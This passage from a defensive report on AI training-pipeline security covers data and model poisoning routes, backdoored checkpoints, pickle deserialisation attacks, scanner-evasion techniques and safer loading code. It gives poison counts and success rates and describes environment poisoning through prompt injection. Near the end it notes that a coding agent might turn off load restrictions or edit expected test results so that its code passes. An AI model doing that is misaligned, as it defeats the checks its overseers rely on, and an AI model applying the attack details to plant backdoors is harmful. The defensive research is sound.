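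**Controls on vendors.** A contract can require the vendor to label every example with its writer's ID, check writers' identities, report break-ins quickly and ask before using subcontractors. These terms make spot checks more effective and limit the clean-up after a poisoning, but they will not stop a dishonest writer.

Spot checks work best together with a limit on each writer's share. Suppose the example company's 40,000 examples come from 400 writers, and none may supply more than 100. The company still audits 400 examples, but it takes one from each writer. A writer who plants 100 poisoned examples then has no clean ones left, so the auditor is certain to draw a poisoned one. If the company drew its 400 at random from the whole set, the chance of missing all 100 would be:

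(1 − 100 ÷ 40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The advantage mostly disappears if the writer has accomplices or false identities. If four writers each plant 25 examples, the probability that all of them escape is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The identity checks in the contract therefore matter as much as the limit.

A public dataset comes with no contract and often no record of who wrote what. The company can pin the version it uses, check who has contributed since the last version, and limit the whole dataset to the small share of the training mix it would allow a single unknown writer.

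### User feedback and preference labels

To poison feedback, an attacker needs accounts on the product or a job as a rater. The attacker usually has less freedom than someone who writes training examples, because raters choose between answers the model has already produced. They can make an existing behaviour more common, but they cannot easily teach the model to write a command it never produces. Raters who can also edit the answers do not have this limit. Research on attacks on preference data includes *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner et al., 2024).

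A little mathematics shows why a large volume of honest feedback is weak protection. A common method gives each answer a score, s, and fits the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Now suppose the example company shows users two suggestions at a time and records which one they keep. Among its million comparisons, 100 concern a little-used encryption library, and users kept the secure suggestion in 70 of them:

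ln(70 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.85

If an attacker adds 40 votes for the insecure suggestion, the count is tied at 70 each and the difference falls to zero. Another 70 votes make it 140 to 70 in favour of the insecure version. The difference is then −0.69, so training pushes the model towards that version. The attacker has supplied 110 votes, about 0.01% of the total. This example is simplified, because a real scoring model also applies what it learned about security from other subjects, which would weaken the effect somewhat. But the relevant poison rate is the share of votes on the chosen subject, and on an obscure subject a few votes can make up a large share.

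The company can count only one feedback vote per account on each subject. The attacker would then need 110 accounts to cast 110 votes, which is a real obstacle if accounts cost money and a minor one if they are free. Giving new accounts less weight, or none, makes the attack harder.

The 30-day delay in the company's threat model gives staff time to find fraudulent accounts before the model trains on their votes. This works only if the company keeps each vote linked to an account, so that it can withdraw all of a fraudster's votes at once, and someone looks for fraud during the 30 days. Otherwise the model trains on the same poisoned votes a month later. The delay also makes the model slower to respond to honest complaints.

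With paid raters, the company can send some comparisons to two people who do not know each other and include others whose correct answer it already knows. Statistical tests for unusual voting can supplement these checks. For a coding assistant, though, the best control is probably to stop asking users about security, because many cannot tell a secure suggestion from an insecure one that also works. The company could use their votes to judge style and usefulness, and rely on scanners and specialists to judge security.

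### Traces from a teacher agent

Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, and then fine-tune a cheaper student model on the recorded traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant a prompt injection in it. If the teacher follows the injection, the trace records the bad action as a good example, and the attacker has poisoned the dataset without needing access to it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning, and it is the most original part of their study.

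In τ-Bench, the team put the injection in the output of a tool that looked like part of a compliance system. Of the teacher's 4,000 samples, 200 were poisoned. For the browser, they followed an existing method in which hundreds of agents with different personalities explore websites. A second model looks back at every four steps and writes a goal that would explain them. A third judges whether the steps fit the goal and keeps only traces with high scores. All three roles used Llama-3.1-70B. The judging should have been an obstacle, but 1,242 poisoned samples still reached a dataset of about 54,000. The second model may well have treated odd detours as part of the task, since it writes goals to fit whatever the agent did.

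The team then tested the fine-tuned student on the same injection. It followed the injection in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of browser tasks, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning.

The trigger was the full text of the injection, so the attacker still has to place the injection where the finished agent will read it. The poisoning makes the agent much more obedient to one particular injection, which is a narrower result than a backdoor triggered by a harmless phrase. The baseline was also a student that had not been fine-tuned. In the browser, that student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, against 16.3% after training on the traces, so some of the increase in obedience may come from learning to use the tools. A student trained on clean traces would have been a better comparison.

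Screening helped in one case. The team ran the datasets through four guard models, which are smaller models that flag harmful text. On the browser traces, one called AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the poisoned samples and none of the clean ones. That would leave:

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 380 samples

This is above the 225 that had some effect in the direct attack and below the 454 that worked almost every time. On τ-Bench, the best detector, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, found 20.8% of the poison but also flagged half of the clean data, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card details. It would have left 158 poisoned samples in the data, well above the 100 that had been enough for the attack to work. Against direct poisoning, where the samples contained no injection text, none of the four detectors found more than 8% of the poison on either benchmark.

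**Controls on trace collection.** A developer can run the teacher on sealed copies of websites and tools whose contents it has checked. This removes the outside attacker, but the copies go out of date and offer less of the variety that developers send agents to the live web to find.

If the teacher does need the live web, the developer can give it invented customer data and no real passwords, and block requests to addresses that the task does not require. The developer should also discard any trace in which the teacher tried to reach such an address, because even a blocked attempt to send data teaches the student to try. Each trace should record the site or tool behind every observation, so that the developer can remove all the traces that passed through a site found to be malicious. A limit on the number of traces per site serves the same purpose as the limit on vendors' writers.

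A simple search would also have exposed the poison in these experiments. Every poisoned sample sent data to an address or tool that the customer's task did not need, and the same address or tool appeared a hundred times or more. A list of all destinations in a dataset, sorted by frequency, is short enough for a person to read. This method fails if the attacker uses a tool the agent is supposed to have, such as email, a variant that Boisvert and colleagues mention.

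### Reinforcement learning tasks and graders

To poison reinforcement learning, an attacker has to control the task, the files in the agent's sandbox, or the grader (the program that scores each attempt). The grader is the most useful to an attacker because it determines what the model learns to repeat. Most graders for coding tasks check only whether tests pass. Suppose a task asks for a program that downloads a file, and the test server's security certificate (its proof of identity) is invalid. The program will pass only if it skips the certificate check, so training on this task rewards a dangerous habit even though the task never mentions security. An attacker could write such a task deliberately, but it could also be a careless engineer's mistake.

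Reinforcement learning datasets can be very small. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks in their agent experiment, so one malicious task would have been 0.5% of the total. The model also attempts each task many times.

The closest experiment to this route is *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which poisoned the benchmark tasks of self-improving coding agents. Such an agent attempts the tasks, diagnoses its weaknesses and writes itself new tools. With both models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, two flaws spread from the poisoned tasks to the tools: a skipped certificate check and a backdoor. Other flaws did not reach the tools. For instance, when the poisoned tasks encouraged code injection, the diagnosis by gpt-oss-120b specified a safe version of the tool. In two further cases, the models wrote the vulnerable code even on clean tasks, so an attacker would not have needed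 to poison them.

This is only indirect evidence about training. The agents changed their tools, not their weights, and the researchers had modified the prompt that produces the diagnosis. But it does show that a model can adopt a bad practice from its tasks and generalise it.

Boisvert and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they expect their backdoors to survive it, because an agent that leaks data and then completes the task still gets the full reward. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, clean reinforcement learning strengthened a hidden behaviour that earned rewards, which suggests that Boisvert and colleagues are right. They propose scoring the individual steps as well as the outcome.

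**Controls on tasks and graders.** A second engineer should review each change to grader code, as with a product's release code. The grader should run outside the sandbox so that neither the task's files nor the agent can alter it. For a coding assistant, the grader can also run a vulnerability scanner and subtract points for known flaws, though false alarms will sometimes penalize sound code. Tasks built from public repositories need a limit on how many come from any one owner. It also helps to have a trusted programmer or model write secure solutions to a sample of imported tasks, and somebody should investigate any that fail the tests.

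### Base models that already carry a backdoor

In the last route, the attacker controls a checkpoint that the developer downloads. The attacker can be the original publisher, or someone who modifies a well-known model and uploads the result. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean data would weaken a working backdoor. On τ-Bench the attack success rate stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean samples, and in the browser it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original poison.

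Souly and colleagues, by contrast, nearly eliminated a backdoor with 100,000 clean examples. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflicting results. Boisvert's models had very high poison rates, of 50% and 25%, and the τ-Bench clean-up used a twentieth as much clean data as Souly's, at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples is closer to Boisvert's experiment, so it is safer to plan for the backdoor surviving.

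### How cheaply one person can alter a model

Several practitioners have shown that altering an open-weight model is cheap. The best known is Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the software-security company Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) reports that her test took about an hour and cost less than $100. She first trained a model to write code in a new style, which it kept using even when told to go back. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and on unfamiliar subjects. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

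Antipov doesn't name the model or give a success rate or number of trials. He also mentions no trigger, so the fine-tuning may have generally changed the code the model writes rather than added a backdoor in the strict sense. A general change would be easier to find. The ten examples are not comparable with the hundred that Boisvert's team needed, because Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, while the team's poisoned examples had to work among 4,000 clean samples. Her test is good evidence of the resources a malicious publisher would need, but little evidence of what a vendor's writer would need.

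*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes training a model to classify any email from a chosen domain as safe, using fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a model that quietly emailed data to an outsider when it worked on drug development. Origin presents this as a minimal reproduction of older research. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models with different designs so that they would insert malicious code into particular codebases.

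Coding agents make poisoning more dangerous because they can run the code they write. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. This is separate from malicious code inside a model file, which runs when a program loads the file. *Kerkoporta* (2026) illustrates the effort involved. It plants a backdoor with about 2,400 solved coding tasks and then applies reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 more, using four graphics processors for models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. It puts the resulting models into three common agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

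### Choosing a base model

Developers cannot yet rely on a test to show that a downloaded model is clean. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method called Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and raises an alarm when a task activates them unusually strongly. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless browser tasks. The method needs examples of normal use for comparison, and the examples they used differed too much from the real tasks.

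They also used three OpenAI models to judge the agent's actions as it worked. The table gives the share of malicious actions each model caught and, after the slash, the share of harmless actions it flagged.

| Judge | WebArena-Lite | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

A judge that is perfect on one benchmark and useless on the other is hard to rely on. The team's explanation is that whether a call to an outside service is malicious depends on what the user wanted. The judges date from 2025, and current models may well do better. Two ordinary guard models that monitored the agent during the direct attack made almost no difference. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% on τ-Bench and fell only to about 94% or 95% in the browser.

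*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered their weights so that they no longer refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because the weights already differ from the original, comparing the two files won't show a user whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

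Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It argues that the industry needs records of origin and independent auditors who can examine the data and the training, because engineers cannot reverse-engineer weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that reverse engineering is irrelevant and that integrity is what matters: a signed history of the model, training that others can reproduce, and signs of any tampering.

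The two arguments lead to nearly the same advice for a company choosing a base model. The company should download the model from its original publisher, avoid copies modified by unknown individuals, and prefer publishers who describe their data and release intermediate checkpoints, as the Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams did. A documented origin rules out copies altered by strangers and ties the model to a known publisher with a reputation to lose, but that publisher may still have collected poisoned data from the web without noticing.

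If the product is sensitive enough, the company can fine-tune two base models from unrelated publishers on the same data and compare the code they write for the same security-critical tasks. A backdoor in one base model is unlikely to be in the other, so a flaw that recurs in only one model's code should be investigated. This roughly doubles the cost of fine-tuning, and the comparison can expose a backdoor only if the test prompts happen to include its trigger.

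## Secure coding for programs that load data and models

Malicious code in a downloaded base model can run as soon as a program opens the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no effect until the model runs. Programs in a training pipeline should therefore treat every dataset, configuration file and checkpoint as untrusted input, much as a web server treats form submissions.

The example company's training job opens a base model, 40,000 vendor examples and a settings file. If the job reads them carelessly, any of these files could run an attacker's commands on the training machine, although engineers often think of them as passive data. Any of them could also change what the model learns without running a command, for instance through swapped labels or a learning rate a hundred times too high. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth,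 Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the American standards agency NIST, describes the blurred boundary between code and data as a challenge particular to AI.

### How a pickle file runs code

Deserialisation turns a stored file back into objects in a running program. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can save almost any object, and the training library PyTorch uses it for checkpoints. A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive containing the weights as raw numbers and a small pickle file with instructions for assembling them.

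Those instructions form a small program. Python's unpickler carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the newest item first. A custom object is saved and loaded like this:

1. When a program saves the object, the object's class can supply a function that will rebuild it, along with arguments for that function. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file.
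2. When another program loads the file, the unpickler reads the name, imports the module that contains the function, and puts the function on the stack.
3. It puts the arguments on the stack.
4. It calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.
5. After the last instruction, it returns the item on top of the stack as the finished object.

An attacker can write such a file directly and name a function that has nothing to do with rebuilding a model. The file need not contain any malicious code of its own, because Python comes with functions that run operating-system commands. Python calls the named function in step 4, before the program receives the object, so checking the object afterwards is too late. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

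The pickle format is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and those repositories had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. The download total overstates how often people load pickle files, because about four fifths of the downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer format. Repositories that offered only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

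Insiders can use the same technique. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code-running exploits into checkpoints. Companies should therefore also be careful with checkpoints from their own storage.

### What weights-only loading restricts

PyTorch has a restricted unpickler, which a program selects by setting `weights_only=True`. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the unpickler calls only the functions needed to rebuild tensors (arrays of numbers) and a few simple types, and it cannot import anything while loading. If a file names any other function, loading stops with an error. This has been the default since version 2.6, unless the program supplies its own pickle module.

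A flaw in this restriction became known in April 2025. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious checkpoint could run commands even with `weights_only=True`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. Zhou notes in a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so careful users had relied on it. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so a reviewer who sees `weights_only=True` in a script also needs to know which version of PyTorch will run it.

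A second flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that the restricted unpickler did not properly check some instructions and storage details, so a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed this, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. An engineer who installs PyTorch from Debian's package repository could easily get a vulnerable version.

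PyTorch acknowledges that weights-only loading does not stop a file from exhausting the machine's resources and may still allow memory corruption. The reference page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, also warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. Weights-only loading is a good default because it greatly limits the attack, and it works best on a current version of PyTorch and on a machine with few privileges.

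The restricted unpickler also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model it would reject. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, responded by switching off the restriction for all their users. A narrower solution is to read the missing class's code, then add that class to the permitted list. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a good example from a large-scale training framework, where a loader for one kind of extra checkpoint data accepts only plain containers, numbers and tensor parts.

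### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face and many other companies scan pickle files for dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders on 84 malicious models (some real, some synthetic) and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
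| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for four kinds of system call | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | Permits only functions on a fixed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits functions that the model's own library needs | 0 | 51 |

Weights-only loading would work better for most developers of language models than the 95 blocked models suggest. All 95 came from four libraries, three of which handle images or audio, and weights-only loading accepted every model from the other twelve. PickleBall, the team's own tool, does better because it analyses each library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need. However, its lists of permitted functions are broad, letting a file import at least 767 functions and classes and call at least 61 of them. The team concedes that an attacker might combine permitted functions into an attack, though nobody has yet seen this happen.

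The nine files ModelScan missed show why a list of forbidden functions is a weak defence. Five used dangerous functions that were not on the list, and three fetched their payload from a second file during loading. ModelScan stopped reading the ninth at the first of several "stop" instructions, so it missed the rest of the file.

A scanner can also misread a file that Python loads normally. Pickle has no official specification, and Python contains three programs that read it. Two load files, and the third, which scanners commonly rely on, only lists the instructions. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated random valid pickle files, gave each one to all three programs, and compared their errors and internal states. It found 14 disagreements, four of which could get a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face. Python's maintainers have released six fixes so far.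 A malicious file can exploit such a disagreement by crashing the scanner but still loading normally, and attackers have already uploaded files like this to Hugging Face. A pipeline should therefore reject any file that the scanner fails to finish scanning.

New gaps keep appearing in picklescan, a widely used scanner. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) records a parsing flaw from August 2025 that also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026) reports that in February 2026 simple obfuscation could hide a call to one of Python's best-known dangerous functions. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes a later flaw, in versions before 1.0.4, that let attackers bypass the list of blocked functions. A scanner is worth running because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean scan is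 a poor reason to load a pickle file without restrictions.

### How safetensors removes the problem

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to hold weights and nothing that a program could run. As Hugging Face documents it, a file has three parts:

- Eight bytes give the length of the header.
- The header, in the plain-text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file.
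- The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers at four bytes each, the header entry would be:

```json
{"weight1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024], "data_offsets": [0, 4194304]}}
```

A loader can check the entry by multiplication, since 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304. It then copies those bytes into memory as numbers. The format has no instruction for importing a module or calling a function, so the loader doesn't need a list of forbidden ones. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting memory. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a program can also read the header without fetching the weights. A company can therefore compare a model's tensors with the expected list before downloading the weights.

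In code, the choice looks like this:

```python
# Unsafe: can call any function that the file names
weights = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=False)

# Safer, with PyTorch 2.10.0 or later
weights = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)

# Best: the file contains no instructions
weights = safetensors.torch.load_file("model.safetensors")
```

Engineers can enforce weights-only loading automatically. Bandit, a free tool that examines Python code, includes a check called *B614* that flags unsafe uses of `torch.load`. Setting PyTorch's environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` imposes the restriction on every `torch.load` call, including those inside third-party libraries.

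The tools around a safe format can still be unsafe. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in 2023. Its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* lists a flaw that let malicious PyTorch files run code in the tool that converted them to safetensors. A company converting such files should use a disposable machine with no passwords and no internet connection. The review also found that loosely specified JSON could lead two programs to read the same header differently, and that the library did not check for exceptional values, such as infinities and NaN (not a number). A loader can refuse weights that contain these values.

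Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, and verifying who made the file requires a signature. The format also covers only the weights, and a repository can contain other files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A company that opened every file in such a repository would be exposed to any malicious code in the pickle file, even if the weights were in safetensors.

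### Other files that can run code

**Code from a model repository.** Some models need their own Python files, which Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs if the programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The publisher can change that code between downloads.

```python
# Unsafe: runs whatever code the repository contains today
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, trust_remote_code=True)

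# Safer: no repository code, a fixed version, no pickle
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    name, revision=REVIEWED_COMMIT,
    trust_remote_code=False, use_safetensors=True)
```

If the model needs its own code to work, an engineer should read that code and copy it into the company's repository, where changes go through normal review. Hugging Face's datasets library had the same problem because it ran loading scripts that came with the data, until version 4.0 dropped them in 2025.

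**Configuration that names functions.** Training programs often let a settings file choose the loss function or optimiser. Importing whatever name the file gives is flexible, but it has the same weakness as pickle.

```python
# Unsafe: the file can name any function Python can import
module, name = config["loss"].rsplit(".", 1)
loss = getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)

# Safer: the file can choose only from this list
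LOSSES = {"cross_entropy": cross_entropy, "preference": preference_loss}
loss = LOSSES[config["loss"]]
```

Researchers who try a new loss function every day may find the list inconvenient. They can keep the flexible version for experiments on machines that hold no sensitive data, and use the list for any model the company plans to release.

**YAML** is a common text format for settings. Some loading functions in PyYAML, the usual Python library for it, can build arbitrary Python objects, and building them may run code.

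```python
config = yaml.unsafe_load(file)  # Unsafe
config = yaml.safe_load(file)    # Safer: plain values only
```

Datasets often come as tar archives, which store a path for each file. If a path points outside the destination folder, extracting the archive could overwrite a training script or a password file.

```python
archive.extractall(folder, filter="fully_trusted")  # Unsafe
archive.extractall(folder, filter="data")           # Safer
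```

Python versions before 3.14 use the unsafe behaviour if the programmer doesn't specify a filter. The "data" filter also had vulnerabilities, which Python's maintainers fixed in June 2025, so programs that rely on it need a release that includes the fixes. The program should also limit the total unpacked size, because a small archive can expand to fill a disk.

**Chat templates.** The chat template that comes with a downloaded model is written in a small programming language called Jinja. If a program runs the template without restrictions, the model's publisher can use it to run other code. The Python version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, had this flaw until 2024.

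```python
template = jinja2.Environment().from_string(text)  # Unsafe

template = jinja2.sandbox.ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment(
    ).from_string(text)                            # Safer
```

The sandbox blocks access to the rest of the machine, but it cannot detect a template that adds a hidden instruction to every conversation. Fine-tuning programs also use the template to format their examples, so an altered template changes what the model learns. The company should compare each template with a copy that somebody has read.

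**Secrets in notebooks.** Data scientists often work in notebooks, which save code and its results in one file. Anyone who receives the file can read passwords typed into the code or printed in the results.

```python
token = "the-actual-token"           # Unsafe
token = os.environ["DATASET_TOKEN"]  # Safer
```

Booth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for secrets in plain text, and OWASP recommends a dedicated secret manager. If a secret leaks, the company has to revoke it, because deleting it from the current file leaves it in earlier versions.

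All of these safer versions depend on the loading libraries being sound, because a malicious package can do anything a malicious pickle can.

### Code that corrupts learning without an intrusion

A change to the training code can damage a model even if every file loads safely. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this by altering only the code that calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They called the attack blind because the attacker could not change the training data, watch the code run or see the finished model. During training, the altered code made poisoned copies of the inputs in memory and balanced the backdoor against the normal task so that the model learned both. In one image classifier, changing a single pixel triggered the backdoor.

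The stored dataset stayed clean throughout, so scanning it would have found nothing. The models tested classified pictures and text rather than generating them, but generative models also learn by reducing a loss, and nothing in the method obviously depends on whether a model classifies or generates.

Simpler changes could also do harm. If someone swaps the names of the "preferred" and "rejected" columns in one vendor's preference data, the model learns to favour the answers that raters disliked. Someone could add a filter exception for a single website, with a comment saying that the site's pages are unusually short. Someone could also raise the sampling weight of one source so that a few poisoned documents appear many times. Repeated copies probably teach the model less than new documents would, but they take the attacker no extra work. Each of these changes takes about one line and could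 equally be an honest mistake.

### Tests for data code

**Schema checks.** A schema lists the fields a file must have, with the type and permitted range of each. It catches mistakes that safe loading lets through. Consider these two settings:

```yaml
languages: [de, no, sv]
learning_rate: 1e-5
```

PyYAML reads `no`, the code for Norwegian, as the value "false", so a program might silently drop all Norwegian documents. It also reads `1e-5` as text because the number has no decimal point. A schema that requires a list of known language codes and a learning rate between, say, 0.0000001 and 0.01 would reject the file. It should also reject fields it does not recognise, because a misspelt setting would otherwise have no effect and give no warning. But a schema cannot detect a value that is valid but wrong, such as the swapped preference columns.

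**Fixed batches with known outputs.** The company keeps a small set of examples and the exact results they should produce at each step, including the tokens, the labels and the loss. Suppose that a test model gives the correct tokens in a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The standard loss is the average negative logarithm:

(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.767

If somebody changes the code so that the second token counts double, the result becomes:

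(0.693 + 2 × 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.922

If a code change alters the pipeline's output on a fixed set of test records, the test fails and the engineer has to explain the change. One preference pair with a known answer would expose a swap of the preferred and rejected columns, and a few documents that the data filter must drop would show whether the filter still works. The engineer who changes the code should not be able to change the expected results without someone else's approval.

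Tampering that waits for a condition, such as the ten-thousandth step or a certain word, will pass these tests. To look for it, the company can save a checkpoint during the real run, repeat the next few steps with a separate, simpler implementation of the loss, and compare the resulting weights. Comparing only the reported loss is not enough, because tampered code could report one number and train on another. If the tampering affects 1% of steps, the chance that 500 randomly chosen steps all miss it is:

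0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A change that affects only one step in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of being missed. Processors also round slightly differently, so the company has to allow some tolerance in the comparison, and a very slight change could go undetected within it.

**Reproducible shuffling.** Training programs shuffle their data with random numbers, but the same starting number (the seed) and the same data should always give the same order. The company can then produce the full list of document identifiers on a second machine before training starts, and check that the training job follows it. Any change to the sampling weights changes the list. After an incident, the list also shows which checkpoints were saved before the model first trained on a poisoned document.

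Even without an exact list, counting helps. If a source should supply 0.1% of a million randomly drawn examples, the expected count is 1,000, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

An attacker who raised the source's weight by half would push the count to about 1,500, which is far too high to be chance.

A second person should review changes to data filters, because a one-line change can look harmless while affecting millions of documents. The reviewer should see the change's effect as well as the code. An automatic job can run the old and new filters on the same 100,000 documents and list every document whose result changed, grouped by website. An exception for a single site would stand out in this list if the sample includes some of its pages. The sample may not include any pages from a small site, so the reviewer still has to read the code.

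### Reviewing code written by AI

Booth and colleagues treat code from people and code from AI alike, because they think developers should check all of it before use. That is the right starting point, but a coding agent creates extra difficulties in a training pipeline. One is that it may take the quickest route to a working program. When weights-only loading fails, PyTorch's error message says that turning the restriction off will probably solve the problem, but that this should be done only for a trusted file. An agent told to get the job running might turn it off without knowing where the file came from. Setting the environment variable that forces weights-only loading helps prevent this, as long as the agent cannot change it.

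An agent that breaks a test might also update the expected result to match its new code. The company can prevent this by keeping the expected results where the agent has no write access. The agent's model might also carry a backdoor, so the agent should not be the only reviewer of its code. A second model from an unrelated publisher can help review large amounts of code, but a person should approve changes to loss functions, filters and sampling, which are usually a small part of the code.

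### What NIST SP 800-218A recommends

NIST published SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, in July 2024. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general list of good software practices, and developers are meant to use the two together. The framework has four groups of practices, for preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice contains numbered tasks, and SP 800-218A gives each task a high, medium or low priority for AI and adds recommendations (things an organisation should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) and notes.

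Some tasks are new, including a whole practice, PW.3, on checking training data before use. The tasks that matter most for a training pipeline are these:

| Task | Subject | Priority | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.2 | Stored training data | High | Monitor it continuously for changes |
| PW.3.1 | Training data before use | High | Look for poisoning and tampering; verify its origin where known |
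| PW.3.2 | Origin of data | Medium | Record it, and record which data have no known origin |
| PS.1.3 | Weights and configuration | High | Keep them apart from training data; restrict access; consider measures such as hashes and signatures |
| PW.4.4 | Acquired models and datasets | High | Verify, scan and test them before use |
| PW.5.1 | Code that handles inputs | High | Validate inputs and drop or clean faulty ones |
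| PW.6.1 | Build tools and file formats | Low | Consider safer formats for saved models |
| PW.7.2 | Code review and analysis | High | Scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors |
| PW.8.2 | Testing | High | Retest after retraining or adding a data source |

The document's low priority for safer file formats is hard to defend, given how often pickle flaws have appeared since. The advice is probably ranked low because it sits under a general task about compilers and build tools. A team that works through the high-priority tasks first should move this advice up, since switching to safetensors usually takes little effort.

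The document makes scanning every model for backdoors a high priority, but developers have no dependable test for them, and it does not offer one. It mostly describes what to do without explaining how. NIST said it was considering adding implementation examples to a later version.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed NIST to write the document, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. NIST has not withdrawn the guidance, and it updated its announcement of the document (2024) in June 2025. The revocation matters less because NIST issued the document under its duties in a 2014 law on federal information security, and organisations outside government were always free to ignore it.

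Private contracts can still make it binding. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a developer agree on who is responsible for each task and how each side will show it has done its part. A customer of the example company could therefore ask for evidence on PW.3.1 and PS.1.3, and the company could provide its schema checks, test results and access records.

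## Compromised packages, build systems and credentials

The example company put dependencies, the outside packages that its training job imports, at the top of its threat table. In 2026, attackers took over several packages that AI developers use every day. They wanted credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, but a stolen credential may also give access to a developer's stored training data.

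### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Mercor

The chain of attacks in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in their build system, the machines that automatically test, package and publish their code. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system on GitHub and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. If Aqua had used tokens that expire within hours, the ones it missed would have stopped working long before the attackers used them on 19 March.

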